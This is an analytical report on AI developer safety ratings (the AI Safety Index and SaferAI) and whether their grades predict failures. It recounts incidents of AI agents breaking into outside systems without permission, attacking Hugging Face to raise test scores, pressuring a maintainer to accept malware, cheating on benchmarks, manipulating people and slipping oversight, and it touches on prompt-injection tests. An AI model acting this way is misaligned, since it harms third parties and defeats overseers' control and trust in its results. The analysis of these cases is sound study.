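SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, covered research papers and technical reports as well as frameworks. It later rated only frameworks, partly because the broader approach gave an advantage to companies that publish a lot. By July 2025 it was using 65 criteria. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported that even companies known for emphasising safety, such as Anthropic, were far from strong risk management.

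### Likelihood, damage, response and disclosure

Neither rating sorts its indicators by whether they concern the chance of a failure or the harm it would do. The table roughly groups the Index's 37 indicators by what each could best help a reader judge, though some would fit in more than one row.

| What it could bear on | Indicators in the Index | Examples from the Index | Examples from SaferAI |
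|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of failure | 20 | Outside testing before release; safety benchmarks; safeguards that survive further training | Filters against misuse; security against theft of model weights |
| Size of the damage | 3 | Tests for dangerous capabilities; trials of how much a model helps people do harm; military use | Limits on acceptable deaths or losses; severity of threat scenarios |
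| Ability to respond | 3 | Response to major incidents; reports of incidents to governments; watermarks that help trace AI output | Monitoring after release; commitments to pause |
| Disclosure alone | 7 | Publishing the standing instructions a company gives its model; reporting to the G7; answering the institute's survey | Publishing information about how the company manages risk |
| Promises and political positions | 4 | Signing the EU's code of practice; lobbying on AI laws | None |

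More than half of the indicators concern the likelihood of a disaster, but most of these do not measure it directly. For example, an independent test before release lowers that likelihood only if the testers are good and the company acts on the faults they find.

The three indicators under damage are weaker evidence than they look. Reviewers give a company credit for running tests for dangerous capabilities, whatever the tests show. If one company finds that its model could help a novice make a biological weapon, and another runs equally good tests and finds nothing, both deserve the same grade on this indicator, although the first company's model could do far more harm. The indicator for trials of how much a model helps people do harm doesn't distinguish between the companies, because none of the nine ran such trials on the models that the Index examined. The indicator for military use comes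 closer to measuring potential damage, but it also covers the company's rules and safeguards for such work. No indicator counts a company's users or the businesses that rely on it.

Disclosure can make a company safer indirectly, since outsiders can spot mistakes and hold the company to its word. But how much a company publishes is not a reliable guide to how careful it is. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced by researchers at Stanford and three other American universities, measures only disclosure, so its scores don't show how safe a company's models are. In the 2025 edition, IBM scored 95 out of 100, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026). The average fell from 58 to 40 in a year, though the researchers had also changed the criteria.

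If the institute dropped the information-sharing domain from the AI Safety Index, the order of companies would stay the same, except perhaps for Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Companies that disclose more also tend to do better in the other domains. That may be because they are more careful, or because reviewers can give credit only for precautions they know about. Readers cannot use the Index to distinguish between these explanations.

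### Outcomes mixed in with practices

Some of the indicators measure results rather than precautions. Safety benchmarks test how a model behaves, such as whether it refuses dangerous requests. The major incidents indicator covers harm that a company's products have caused or allegedly caused, and how the company responded. Both are in the current harms domain, where xAI received an F in large part because of reports that people used its Grok model to produce sexual images of minors.

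Incidents can show that a company's precautions failed, even if they looked good on paper. But the number of incidents also depends on how many people use the product. Suppose two developers are equally careless, and each product causes one serious incident a year for every 100 million users. A developer with a billion users would have about ten incidents a year, and one with 10 million users would have about one every ten years. A reviewer who compared their records without adjusting for the number of users would rate the smaller developer much safer, and the safety rating would then partly measure impact.

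Benchmarks avoid this problem because every model faces the same questions, but they cover only part of what can go wrong. The Future of Life Institute itself advises readers to treat benchmark results as a floor. Its reviewers noted that some companies with strong scores had also released products linked to serious harm, including alleged deaths. Other researchers test models in conditions closer to how people now use them. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a tracker of how models behave as autonomous agents. The tracker found large differences between leading models, with the worst results among those with open weights. Such tests rate models rather than companies, so they could show how often a model misbehaves but not whether its developer would notice and withdraw it.

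### One standard, whatever the company's size

The institute tells its reviewers to grade against absolute standards, regardless of a company's size or location. Two equally careful AI developers should therefore get the same grade from the Index, even if one could do a hundred times more damage. The Basel score, by contrast, does not measure how carefully a bank is run.

A single standard makes grades easy to compare, and a large company can't get a better grade just because it is important. But the standard may be too strict for a small developer with weaker models. An outside audit or a controlled trial of dangerous uses costs a small company a larger share of its budget, and there may be less danger to find.

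Mistral, the French developer that came last, objects instead that the Index penalises developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). It argues that its customers decide how to adapt and deploy its models, so they can build in the controls their situation requires.

The complaint has some merit for a few indicators, such as whether a developer prevents customers from training safeguards out of a model. A developer that releases the weights can hardly prevent this. But releasing them also increases the risk, because malicious users can remove the safeguards too, and the developer can't recall the copies. Companies that release weights can still publish a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy. Z.ai, which also releases open-weight models, came fifth.

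### Who gets rated

Impact enters the Index only through the choice of companies. The institute looks mainly for those that have released the most capable models. For the 2026 edition, it consulted the 11 April rankings on Arena, a website where users compare models' answers. It also considered whether a company was still investing in new models, and wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia.

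Capability therefore helps determine which companies are graded, but a higher rank on Arena does not subject a company to a stricter standard. The institute also applies the entry test loosely. It kept DeepSeek for one more edition because of DeepSeek's continued research, even though the company had no model in the top ten when the institute made its choice. And users' preference for a model's answers is only a rough sign of how much harm the model could do.

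SaferAI's paper covers only the companies that published a framework after promising to do so at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Six others, including Mistral and Z.ai (listed as Zhipu AI, its former name), made the promise but had not published a framework, so they have no score. Cohere comes last with 8%, and anyone reading only the table could think it was the least responsible of all. In the Index, by contrast, a company without a framework is still ranked but gets a low grade for lacking one, though reviewers may raise the grade slightly if the company has signed relevant commitments or has a dedicated safety team.

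### The same evidence in both ratings

The Index is not independent of SaferAI, because the Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and draws on evidence SaferAI provided for the safety frameworks domain. An earlier evidence sheet from the Future of Life Institute (2025) uses headings that follow SaferAI's numbering, such as "4.1 Decision Making". The institute's own reviewers still decide the grades.

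Five companies appear in both.

| Company | SaferAI's overall score | Index grade for safety frameworks | Index overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | 2.28 |
| Meta | 21% | C- | 1.32 |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | 2.01 |
| xAI | 16% | D | 0.65 |

The order is the same except for Meta and Google DeepMind, which are one percentage point apart in SaferAI's scores. Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead because its framework has more explicit commitments on threat scenarios and monitoring after release, while Google DeepMind's uses more discretionary wording. The Index gives Google DeepMind a much higher overall score because it also counts factors such as testing and research.

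SaferAI gives Anthropic's framework 34%, while the Index gives it a B-, although the Index's reviewers looked at a later version. SaferAI's percentages measure how close a framework comes to an ideal, so they aren't comparable to school marks.

Averaging the two ratings would count safety frameworks twice, so a company could raise both scores by rewriting one document. If both ratings were on the same scale and had equal weight, safety frameworks would make up 58% of the average (50% through SaferAI and about 8% through the Index).

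The Index's existential safety domain also draws on the record of safety research kept by AI Lab Watch, Zach Stein-Perlman's project to rate developers. Agreement between these ratings is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if each group had collected all its own data.

### Limits the raters acknowledge

Both groups depend heavily on what companies choose to write down. The Future of Life Institute says it can't independently verify companies' claims, so it has to assume that official reports are true. It has trouble distinguishing a company with poor precautions from one that doesn't describe its precautions. It also acknowledges that its method may undervalue safety culture, which is hard to document.

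Security is a serious gap in both ratings, because theft of a model's weights is one of the main ways a developer can fail. The institute can't assess how much companies spend on protecting the weights, since they rarely disclose it. SaferAI's security criteria cover only the commitments a company makes in its framework. Both ratings deal mainly with misuse and with models acting outside their authority, and neither covers outages or bankruptcy.

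Stelling and colleagues also point out that their scores reflect whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is good. A company can score well for setting a danger threshold that is too high to catch anything, or for hiring an auditor who lacks the necessary skill. A company can also break its promises, as when xAI released Grok 4 without the usual report on the model, even though its framework committed it to sharing its evaluation results.

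The ratings also depend on the raters' judgment. Two reviewers for the Index may weigh the same evidence differently, and the institute acknowledges that this discretion makes grades less consistent. SaferAI's detailed criteria leave less room for it, but its researchers still have to decide whether a passage deserves 25% or 50%.

The raters also have their own interests. The Future of Life Institute campaigns on AI policy, and one of its indicators is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence for now. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi company that ranked third in SaferAI's paper. SaferAI discloses this, and readers can check the published reasons for G42's scores. But bank supervisors would not normally let a consultant grade a document it had helped a client write, so G42's place above Meta and Google DeepMind deserves more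 caution.

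## Do the safety ratings show how likely a developer is to fail?

If a safety grade measures how likely an AI developer is to fail, developers with better grades should later have fewer serious failures for the same exposure. A developer's exposure is the number of chances it has to fail, such as the hours its models spend working for customers or the number of tests it runs on them. The grade also has to come before the failures, because a grade lowered after an accident didn't predict that accident.

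### A test that credit ratings pass

S&P Global rates companies by how likely they are to repay their debts. Its records, which go back to 1981 and include thousands of defaults, show how often companies with each rating defaulted. On average, roughly 0.15% of companies rated BBB defaulted within a year, as did about 0.6% of those rated BB, about 3% of those rated B, and more than a quarter of those in the lowest group. A company rated B was therefore about 20 times as likely to default as one rated BBB.

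Exposure is easy to measure for credit ratings because each company counts once for every year it is rated. Defaults are also hard to hide because a lender doesn't get paid. Even so, the ratings are better at ranking companies than at giving each one a fixed probability of default, because far more B-rated companies default in a recession than in a boom. Ratings that work for one kind of debt may also not work for another. Before 2008, the rating agencies gave their top grade to many mortgage securities with only a short record, and had to downgrade a great many of them when borrowers stopped paying.

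By a rough calculation, a similar test of AI developers would need about 70 comparable, independent incidents. This assumes that developers with good grades have half as many incidents as developers with poor grades, for the same exposure, and that the test should have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Waiting for 70 disasters would be unacceptable, so the test would have to use smaller incidents and assume that companies with many small failures are also more likely to have a large one.

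### Incidents disclosed after the grades

The Summer 2026 AI Safety Index stopped taking evidence on 3 June. Over the next four months, the four companies with the highest grades all acknowledged that their models had got into other organisations' computer systems without permission. Most of the entries below come from the Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), and the dates of the Hugging Face attack and the November disclosure come from Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*.

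| Company | Grade | Date of event | Date disclosed | Who it affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | By late July | 30 July | Three organisations that Anthropic did not name |
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | 18 July | 9 October | A Philadelphia police website, which received a false tip about an unsolved murder |
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | Summer | 23 October | A person maintaining software on GitHub, whom the model pressed to accept malware |
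| OpenAI | C (2.28) | 18 June | 24 September, by Australia's prime minister | An Australian government portal for health statistics |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | 11–13 July | 21 July | Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | A few weeks before disclosure | 18 November | Nobody: an agent wrote scripts to copy outgoing email secretly but never ran them |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | May | 18 September | Three companies |
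| Meta | D+ (1.32) | By early August | 5 August | One company that Meta did not name |

The attack on Hugging Face is the most serious of these. Roughly 700 OpenAI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) took part, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*. The agents were taking a test of their hacking skills and attacked the company to improve their results. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and one of the Index's reviewers, calls such events a significant loss of control and warns that they could easily happen in financial markets.

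The damage in the other cases varied. Anthropic disclosed four break-ins between July and September, one more than in its first announcement. In one, a model read a user's personal information, and in another, a model downloaded a business's user data and deleted records. Meta's model changed the internal systems of the company it entered. The Australian portal held only aggregate figures, and the government said the agent had seen no personal information.

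Some events are harder to place in a table. Boston 25 News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* adds that an Anthropic model submitted forms to an unnamed government website when it should have stopped before sending them. The research lab Transluce reported failed attempts to break into a Canadian government website on 28 May and 9 June, but could not confidently attribute them to OpenAI.

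Anthropic also suffered a break-in, which Sabah's *Yapay zeka devi Anthropic, başka bir yapay zeka tarafından hacklendi!* (2026), a Turkish newspaper report from late October, blames on another AI. Anthropic confirmed that an intruder had reached some of its sales, personnel and IT systems, but said that users' messages, its source code and its model weights were safe. If the intruder had taken the weights, the break-in could have been worse than anything in the table.

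The Associated Press names no developer outside the top four, but some of the other five have had incidents too. The Index had already counted xAI's sexual images of minors and a case in which an Alibaba model acted without permission. According to Hindustan Times, researchers working with Alibaba's ROME model reported in December 2025 that it had tried to mine cryptocurrency without permission. In October 2026 Cohere said that Alibaba's Qwen3.8 model had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a closed test, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. Cohere is a rival developer, so it has a commercial interest in the claim.

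### Better grades, stronger models and more tests

The companies at the top of the Index tend to have more capable models, run more tests and disclose more of what goes wrong. Each of these adds to the number of known incidents, so the higher counts in the table don't show that companies with good grades are more likely to fail.

Capability matters because a weak model with the same freedom may do nothing harmful. Meta's incident began when Irregular, a company that tests models for several developers, accidentally gave the model access to the internet. A model that couldn't hack would have been unable to use that access to break into another company. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026) quotes an unnamed source who says that tests have to become more complex as models become more capable, which leaves more room for mistakes.

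Testing can raise both a company's grade and its number of accidents. The Index gives credit for testing whether models have dangerous abilities, and many of the break-ins happened during such tests. A company that never tests its models' hacking skills can't lose control of a model during such a test, but it will get a poor grade for risk assessment. The Index's reviewers thought OpenAI had the best risk assessment of all nine companies, weeks before its agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. This isn't a reason to test less, because a company that skips the tests may learn what its model can do only after customers have it.

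Exposure can greatly change a comparison. In an invented example, Developer P runs its agents for 600 million hours in a year and Developer Q runs its agents for 50 million.

| | Developer P | Developer Q |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of use | 600 million | 50 million |
| Incidents disclosed | 12 | 3 |
| Disclosed incidents per million hours | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Share of incidents that the developer finds and discloses | 3 in 4 | 1 in 4 |
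| Actual incidents | 16 | 12 |
| Actual incidents per million hours | 0.027 | 0.24 |

Developer P discloses four times as many incidents as Developer Q, but only a third as many per hour of use. Including hidden incidents, Developer Q's agents are nine times as likely as Developer P's to cause an incident in an hour of use.

For real companies, it isn't obvious which hours to count. Most of the 2026 incidents happened in training or testing, so a company's number of customers is a poor measure of its exposure to them. The number of test runs would be better, but a run that tests hacking is far more dangerous than one that tests arithmetic.

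The UK AI Security Institute's August findings present the same difficulty. The institute recorded 19 cases of models using social engineering, or manipulating people to get a result. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two. If the institute ran both models equally often on similar tasks, Anthropic had the worse model in this respect despite its better grade. If it ran Mythos 5 ten times as often, Anthropic's model had a slightly lower rate.

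### Companies that look find more

Anthropic found its first three break-ins by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, or about one in every 47,000. Another company with the same rate that reviewed only 10,000 runs would have about an 81% chance of finding none. It could then truthfully report no known incidents, and a reader who counted disclosures would think it safer than Anthropic.

The incident count for OpenAI depends heavily on the source. California, which sued the company on 16 November, says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents over 80 times during testing (KPBS, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). The state alleges that OpenAI had disclosed only 28 of these incidents (Focal News, *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies*, 2026). OpenAI has also notified more than 100 organisations that its agents may have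 affected them. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. These figures measure different things, and no court has tested California's allegations. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI developer has identified.

Companies also choose when to disclose. Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that in late July Irregular told Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta about break-ins during its tests. Anthropic went public within days and Meta a week later. Google confirmed its cases on 18 September, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about them. A comparison of the companies' records on 1 September would have missed all three of Google's break-ins, which happened before the Index's evidence cutoff.

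When Fortune (2026) covered a wiki that OpenAI's agents had taken over as a message board, OpenAI responded that the industry has no standard for disclosing this kind of behaviour. That answer suits a company accused of staying silent, but the lack of a standard does make it hard to compare companies. AI developers can decide for themselves what to disclose, whereas a bank can't decide whether a missed payment counts as a default.

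There may be enough incidents for a statistical test. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British organisation that tracks reports of AI systems escaping control, counted 11.3 a day in the 30 days to 7 August, or about 340. Publicity may have raised the count somewhat, because OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack during that period. A researcher would still have to sort the reports by company and seriousness, find out how much each company had used and tested its models, and check that the companies had looked equally hard for problems.

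### Why the incidents don't support the grades either

Differences in exposure can explain why the best-graded companies have so many known incidents, but they could explain almost any record. If Mistral, which came last, had disclosed the most break-ins, people would have taken that as proof that the Index works. Anyone who excuses Anthropic's incidents because of its exposure has to say in advance which results would count against the grades, or the grades can't be tested as predictions.

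The record so far doesn't show which of the four companies are more likely to fail. Anthropic's score is twice Meta's, but both had models that broke into outside systems. Even if the companies' incident rates had matched the order of their grades perfectly, chance alone would produce that match one time in 24.

The incidents weren't independent, either. Irregular describes the break-ins at the four companies during its tests as one issue, so they provide little more evidence about the companies than a single incident would. Similarly, American banks in 2023 were vulnerable to the same rise in interest rates. The shared cause doesn't completely excuse the companies, since a careful developer might have noticed Irregular's mistake or picked a better contractor, but it makes differences between their precautions harder to see.

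Some failures also involved models outside the scope of the grades. For risk assessment, the Index covers each company's current flagship models. The model that drove the Hugging Face attack was one of a group of research models that OpenAI did not intend to release.

The reviewers' written comments were more useful here than the overall grades. They warned that companies were paying too little attention to the risks of using models internally. OpenAI had told them that it finished some outside testing only after a period of broad internal use, and they recommended that it assess these risks earlier. All nine companies got poor grades in the existential safety domain, which covers monitoring of models inside the company, so those grades don't show which company would have trouble first.

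The tracker Whitehead describes, run by the startup Gray Swan, gives every model the same tasks, so all the models have equal exposure. Among other things, it measures how often a model cheats to get a high score, much as OpenAI's agents tried to do.

| Model | Developer's Index grade | Cheated in |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | C | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | C+ | 4.1% |
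| xAI's Grok 4.7 | F | 50.9% |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash | C | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven places, which fits their grades, but Google DeepMind's model did worse than xAI's, which does not. On another test, in which attackers hide malicious instructions in material that the model reads, Google DeepMind's larger Gemini 4 Argon did best, and the attacks succeeded 2.3% of the time. So a developer can do very well against one danger and badly against another, and its own models can differ greatly. These results are also for models rather than companies.

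The letters also have no fixed relation to probability. Anthropic's score is eight times Mistral's, but that doesn't mean Anthropic is one-eighth as likely to fail. In S&P Global's figures, moving from BBB to BB multiplies the default rate by about four, and moving from B to the lowest group multiplies it by about nine. Nobody could have worked out those multiples from the letters without decades of data on defaults.

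### Promises and practice

Another question is whether companies follow their own safety frameworks. A careful study would check whether companies had kept each commitment, then compare those that had with those that hadn't. That requires access to internal records. The published evidence is mainly individual cases, many of them discouraging.

The Future of Life Institute concludes that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI make reassuring public statements that differ from how they behave, so their commitments are an unreliable guide to their practice. Its reviewers also found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba had treated whistleblowers in ways that did not match their policies. The top four companies had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous, so such promises are weak evidence of what a company will do under pressure.

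KPBS reports that OpenAI admitted after the Hugging Face attack that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. California also alleges that the company assured the public of strict controls and constant oversight while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. If a court agrees, the case could become one of the most detailed checks so far of whether a developer kept its public promises. But it would cover only one company, which the state picked because something had gone wrong.

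### What the raters say the grades are for

In a short summary of the Index, the Future of Life Institute (2026) says that its grades are meant to make companies' safety practices visible and comparable, and so create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores do not certify how safely individual models perform in use.

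This is a fair reply to anyone who expects the Index to forecast disasters. A driving instructor can rightly mark a pupil down for not checking the mirrors without being able to estimate the chance of a crash. Testing by outsiders, close monitoring and clear authority to stop a release all plausibly improve safety, even if nobody has measured how much each one helps.

But a rating meant to improve companies' behaviour needs evidence that it does, and the trend is mixed. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth between the Winter 2025 and Summer 2026 editions and published a more detailed framework. xAI fell from fourth to seventh and, for the first time, did not answer the institute's survey. The top-ranked companies weakened their promises to pause despite being graded on them. Meta may have improved because of the Index, because of new laws in Europe and the United States, or because its models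 had become more dangerous. The legal deadlines affected several companies at once, so the change in grades alone can't show which of these mattered.

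## Can an AI developer's impact be scored apart from its safety practices?

An AI developer's impact can be scored apart from its safety practices, though the score would separate damage from likelihood less cleanly than the Basel score does. Several laws already use potential damage to decide which developers have duties, and the developers sort their own models by danger before taking safeguards into account. No regulator appears to publish a ranking of AI developers by impact alone.

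### What the score would contain

The damage an AI developer could cause depends on what its models can do without safeguards, how many people and essential services rely on them, how quickly those users could switch to an alternative, and how far harm could spread.

| What to measure | Data that exist | Data that are missing or private |
|---|---|---|
| What the models can do without safeguards | Developers' tests for dangerous capabilities; estimates of the computing power used in training | The same tests for every developer, with refusals switched off |
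| Who depends on them | Revenue; companies' claims about user numbers; some anonymised usage statistics | How many hospitals, banks and power companies rely on each developer |
| How quickly users could switch | Prices and benchmark scores of rival models | How long a move takes; how much spare computing capacity rivals have |
| How far harm could spread | Whether anyone can download the weights; which tools the models can use | How many copies are running, and what they have permission to change |

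The tests in the first row are a poor measure of risk because, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out, they show what a model can do and not how likely it is to cause harm. This is hardly a drawback for an impact score, which is supposed to leave likelihood out. A bigger problem is that the tests can miss abilities. Testers may give a model less computing time, fewer attempts or worse tools than a later user will, and small changes in the wording of a question can change the result. A test result therefore shows the minimum a model can do, and it partly reflects how hard the testers tried.

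There is less data on dependence. Ziosi and colleagues describe how researchers use surveys, public registers and what developers choose to release to piece together where companies use AI models. User numbers are also a crude guide to dependence. A hundred million people who use a model to tidy up their emails could manage without it for a week, but two hundred hospitals that use it to schedule operations might not.

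The time users need to switch to another developer can matter as much as the number of users. Suppose 10,000 firms handle their orders with one developer's model, and each loses $50,000 for every day the model is down. If they can move to a rival in two days, the outage costs them $1 billion. If they need 30 days, it costs $15 billion. They would all be switching at once, so the time needed would depend on whether rivals had enough capacity to serve them.

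Reach should be a separate part of the score, because a widely used model can do great harm even if it has no especially dangerous abilities. For example, an attacker might hide instructions in web pages that make millions of AI assistants hand over their users' data. If the developer has released the weights, it can't withdraw the faulty version.

These measures have no common unit, and cyber losses, deaths and loss of public trust may not be comparable at all. The Basel Committee handled a milder version of this problem by using shares and equal weights. A score for AI developers could use the same method, but the equal weights would be a convention, as they are for banks.

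### Laws that sort developers by potential damage

According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the EU's AI Act puts a general-purpose model in the systemic-risk category if it has "high impact capabilities". The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Commission can also designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent. According to the Commission's *Recital 111* page, the reasoning is that a model can pose systemic risk through its capabilities or its reach.

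For these designations, the European Commission considers criteria listed in an annex to the Act. They include the model's number of parameters, its training data and the computing power used to train it (Prighter, *Annex XIII*). They also include the number of end-users and the model's reach, which is presumed to be wide once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it (Springlex, *Annex XIII*). In its guidance on AI agents, the Commission adds that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive.

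Three American states use company size instead of reach. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the laws of California and Illinois define a "frontier model" as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. A "large frontier developer" has trained such a model and, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. New York's revised law uses the same two thresholds, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

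| | EU AI Act | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Comparable to the most advanced models; presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Training above 10²⁶ operations |
| Reach | Business users and end-users | Not used |
| Size of the company | Not used | Revenue above $500 million |
| How the tests combine | Either capability or reach can be enough | The strictest duties require both compute and revenue |
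| Quality of safety practice | Not used | Not used |

All of these laws assign duties based on potential damage, and the duties are about safety practice. The EU requires providers in the systemic-risk category to test their models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep intruders out (Smith, Stanley and colleagues, 2024, *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk*). From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will also require large frontier developers to have a yearly outside audit. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, but even a perfect report does not take the developer out of the category.

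A provider in the EU can contest the presumption that its model poses systemic risk. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that the provider must base its case on the model's capabilities. That seems to rule out arguing that strong guardrails make a powerful model harmless enough to escape the rules.

The thresholds are rough measures of danger. California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of destroying more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. But the law covers developers based on computing power and revenue, so nobody has to show that a developer's model could cause that much harm. The bill's backers also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to meet opponents' objections, according to a California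 State Assembly committee analysis.

A fixed threshold also covers more models every year. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says that only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ operations today, but that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Scoring each developer by its share of a total, as Basel does for banks, would avoid this, but the shares would stay the same even if every developer's models became twice as dangerous. California's law instead requires a state department to review the definitions every year from 2027 (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). The department must consider, among other things, whether outsiders can verify which developers the law covers.

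### Developers' own danger levels

Most leading developers have safety frameworks that sort models into levels by what they can do. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) named GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model at the "Critical" level for cyber-attacks. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, but those refusals did not lower the model's level. The level therefore describes impact as the damage a developer's systems could do if its safeguards did not work. The level determines the protections, much as a bank's Basel score determines its capital surcharge.

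These levels are hard to use in a ranking because each company defines its own and decides when a model has reached one. The consequences of reaching a level also differ: Ziosi and colleagues found that Meta's thresholds trigger withholding a model or stopping its development, while those of Anthropic and OpenAI trigger progressively stricter protections. A bank can't define its own size, and a ranking of developers would likewise need someone other than the developer to assign the levels.

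### Why score companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the law should decide whom to regulate mainly by companies' characteristics. They first argue that the computing power used in training has become a worse guide to what a model can do. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which gives better answers when it has more computing time. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at mathematics and coding, although its training almost certainly fell below the 10²⁶ threshold that California was then considering.

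Computing power is also hard to count. It is unclear whether the total should include work wasted when a training run fails and the developer restarts it from a saved copy, or the computing power that another model used to write the training data. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect different states to answer such questions differently, and some developers to arrange their work to stay just below the threshold, as banks do in December.

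A third argument is that danger can come from a combination of models. In one example, a developer has a very capable agent that has no secret knowledge about biological weapons and a much weaker model that has some. Together they could be more dangerous than either alone, which assessing each model separately would miss.

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to financial companies for a similar reason. A lapse inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight, and they think AI developers are more like banks than drug makers. Regulators can approve drugs product by product because a maker's later actions rarely make a drug more dangerous once it has left the factory. As an illustration, Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest regulating any company that spends more than $1 billion a year developing advanced general-purpose AI.

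An impact score should cover everything a developer has, including unreleased models like the ones behind the attack on Hugging Face. It should also cover affiliates, since otherwise a developer could lower its score by splitting itself up. Banking regulators already have rules on common control to prevent this.

Spending can identify the companies worth examining, but it is less useful for ranking them. A company that spends $1 billion on a failed model would score the same as one that spends $1 billion on the world's most capable model. The ranking would have to be based on capability and reach.

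Capability is also hard to score because a developer knows more than anyone else about what its models can do. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if dangerous properties triggered regulation, developers would have a reason not to look for them or disclose them. A ranking would create the same incentive if finding a dangerous ability raised a developer's score and the score brought expensive duties. Having outsiders run the same tests on every developer's models would remove much of the problem. It also helps to presume, as the EU does, that a model above the threshold is dangerous until its provider shows otherwise, because the provider then gains nothing by declining to test.

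### Which precautions change likelihood and which change damage

A developer's expected impact depends on how likely it is to fail and how much damage its failure would do. An impact score should use only the damage, but the two are hard to separate because many precautions affect both.

| Precaution | Effect on likelihood | Effect on damage |
|---|---|---|
| Guarding the weights against theft | Fewer thefts | Little or none |
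| Refusing dangerous requests | Fewer attempts succeed | Attackers who get only partial help may do less harm |
| Giving access only to vetted customers | Fewer people can misuse the model | Outages hurt fewer people |
| Monitoring | Staff stop some attacks before they do harm | Staff cut other attacks short |
| Restricting what an agent can reach | Fewer agents get into outside systems | Agents that misbehave can break less |
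| Incident response | Fewer repeats of the same failure | Victims recover sooner |

Suppose criminals attempt 100 cyber-attacks a year with one developer's model. Each successful attack lasts ten days and costs its victims $20 million a day.

| | Attacks per year | Damage per attack | Damage per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 100 | $200 million | $20 billion |
| With refusals that stop 95% of attempts | 5 | $200 million | $1 billion |
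| With refusals and monitoring | 2.5 | $40 million | $100 million |

The refusals reduce only the number of attacks. Monitoring stops half of the remaining attacks before they start and ends the others after two days, so it reduces both their number and the damage each one does. If the impact score used the $40 million figure, the developer would get credit for good monitoring, and the score would partly measure its safety practices.

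The Basel Committee faced the same choice over countries' plans for winding up failed banks and decided not to give credit for them, partly because many were unfinished. The equivalent for AI developers is to use the $200 million figure. The Committee's reason applies at least as strongly here because many controls on advanced AI have no long record of use, as Ziosi and colleagues note. Another reason not to give credit for safeguards is that in some of the worst cases, such as misuse of stolen weights, they will be gone when the damage happens.

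Measuring damage before safeguards requires a rule for what counts as a safeguard. If a developer removes material on dangerous viruses from a model's training data, that could count as either a safeguard or a way of building a less dangerous model. A sensible rule would depend on how easily an attacker could undo the change. Someone with the weights can train a model to stop refusing requests, so refusals are a safeguard and shouldn't lower the score. If restoring the missing knowledge would take a team of specialists many months, the model is less dangerous, much as a bank that sells part of its business is less important.

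Even with this rule, damage and likelihood cannot be fully separated, because greater capability raises both. Ziosi and colleagues describe criminals who use AI to collect email addresses, write malware and compose convincing messages for ransomware attacks on small firms. The model reduces the skill and time each attack takes, so there are more attacks and more of them succeed. If the model in the example were worse at hacking, there would be fewer than 100 attempts a year.

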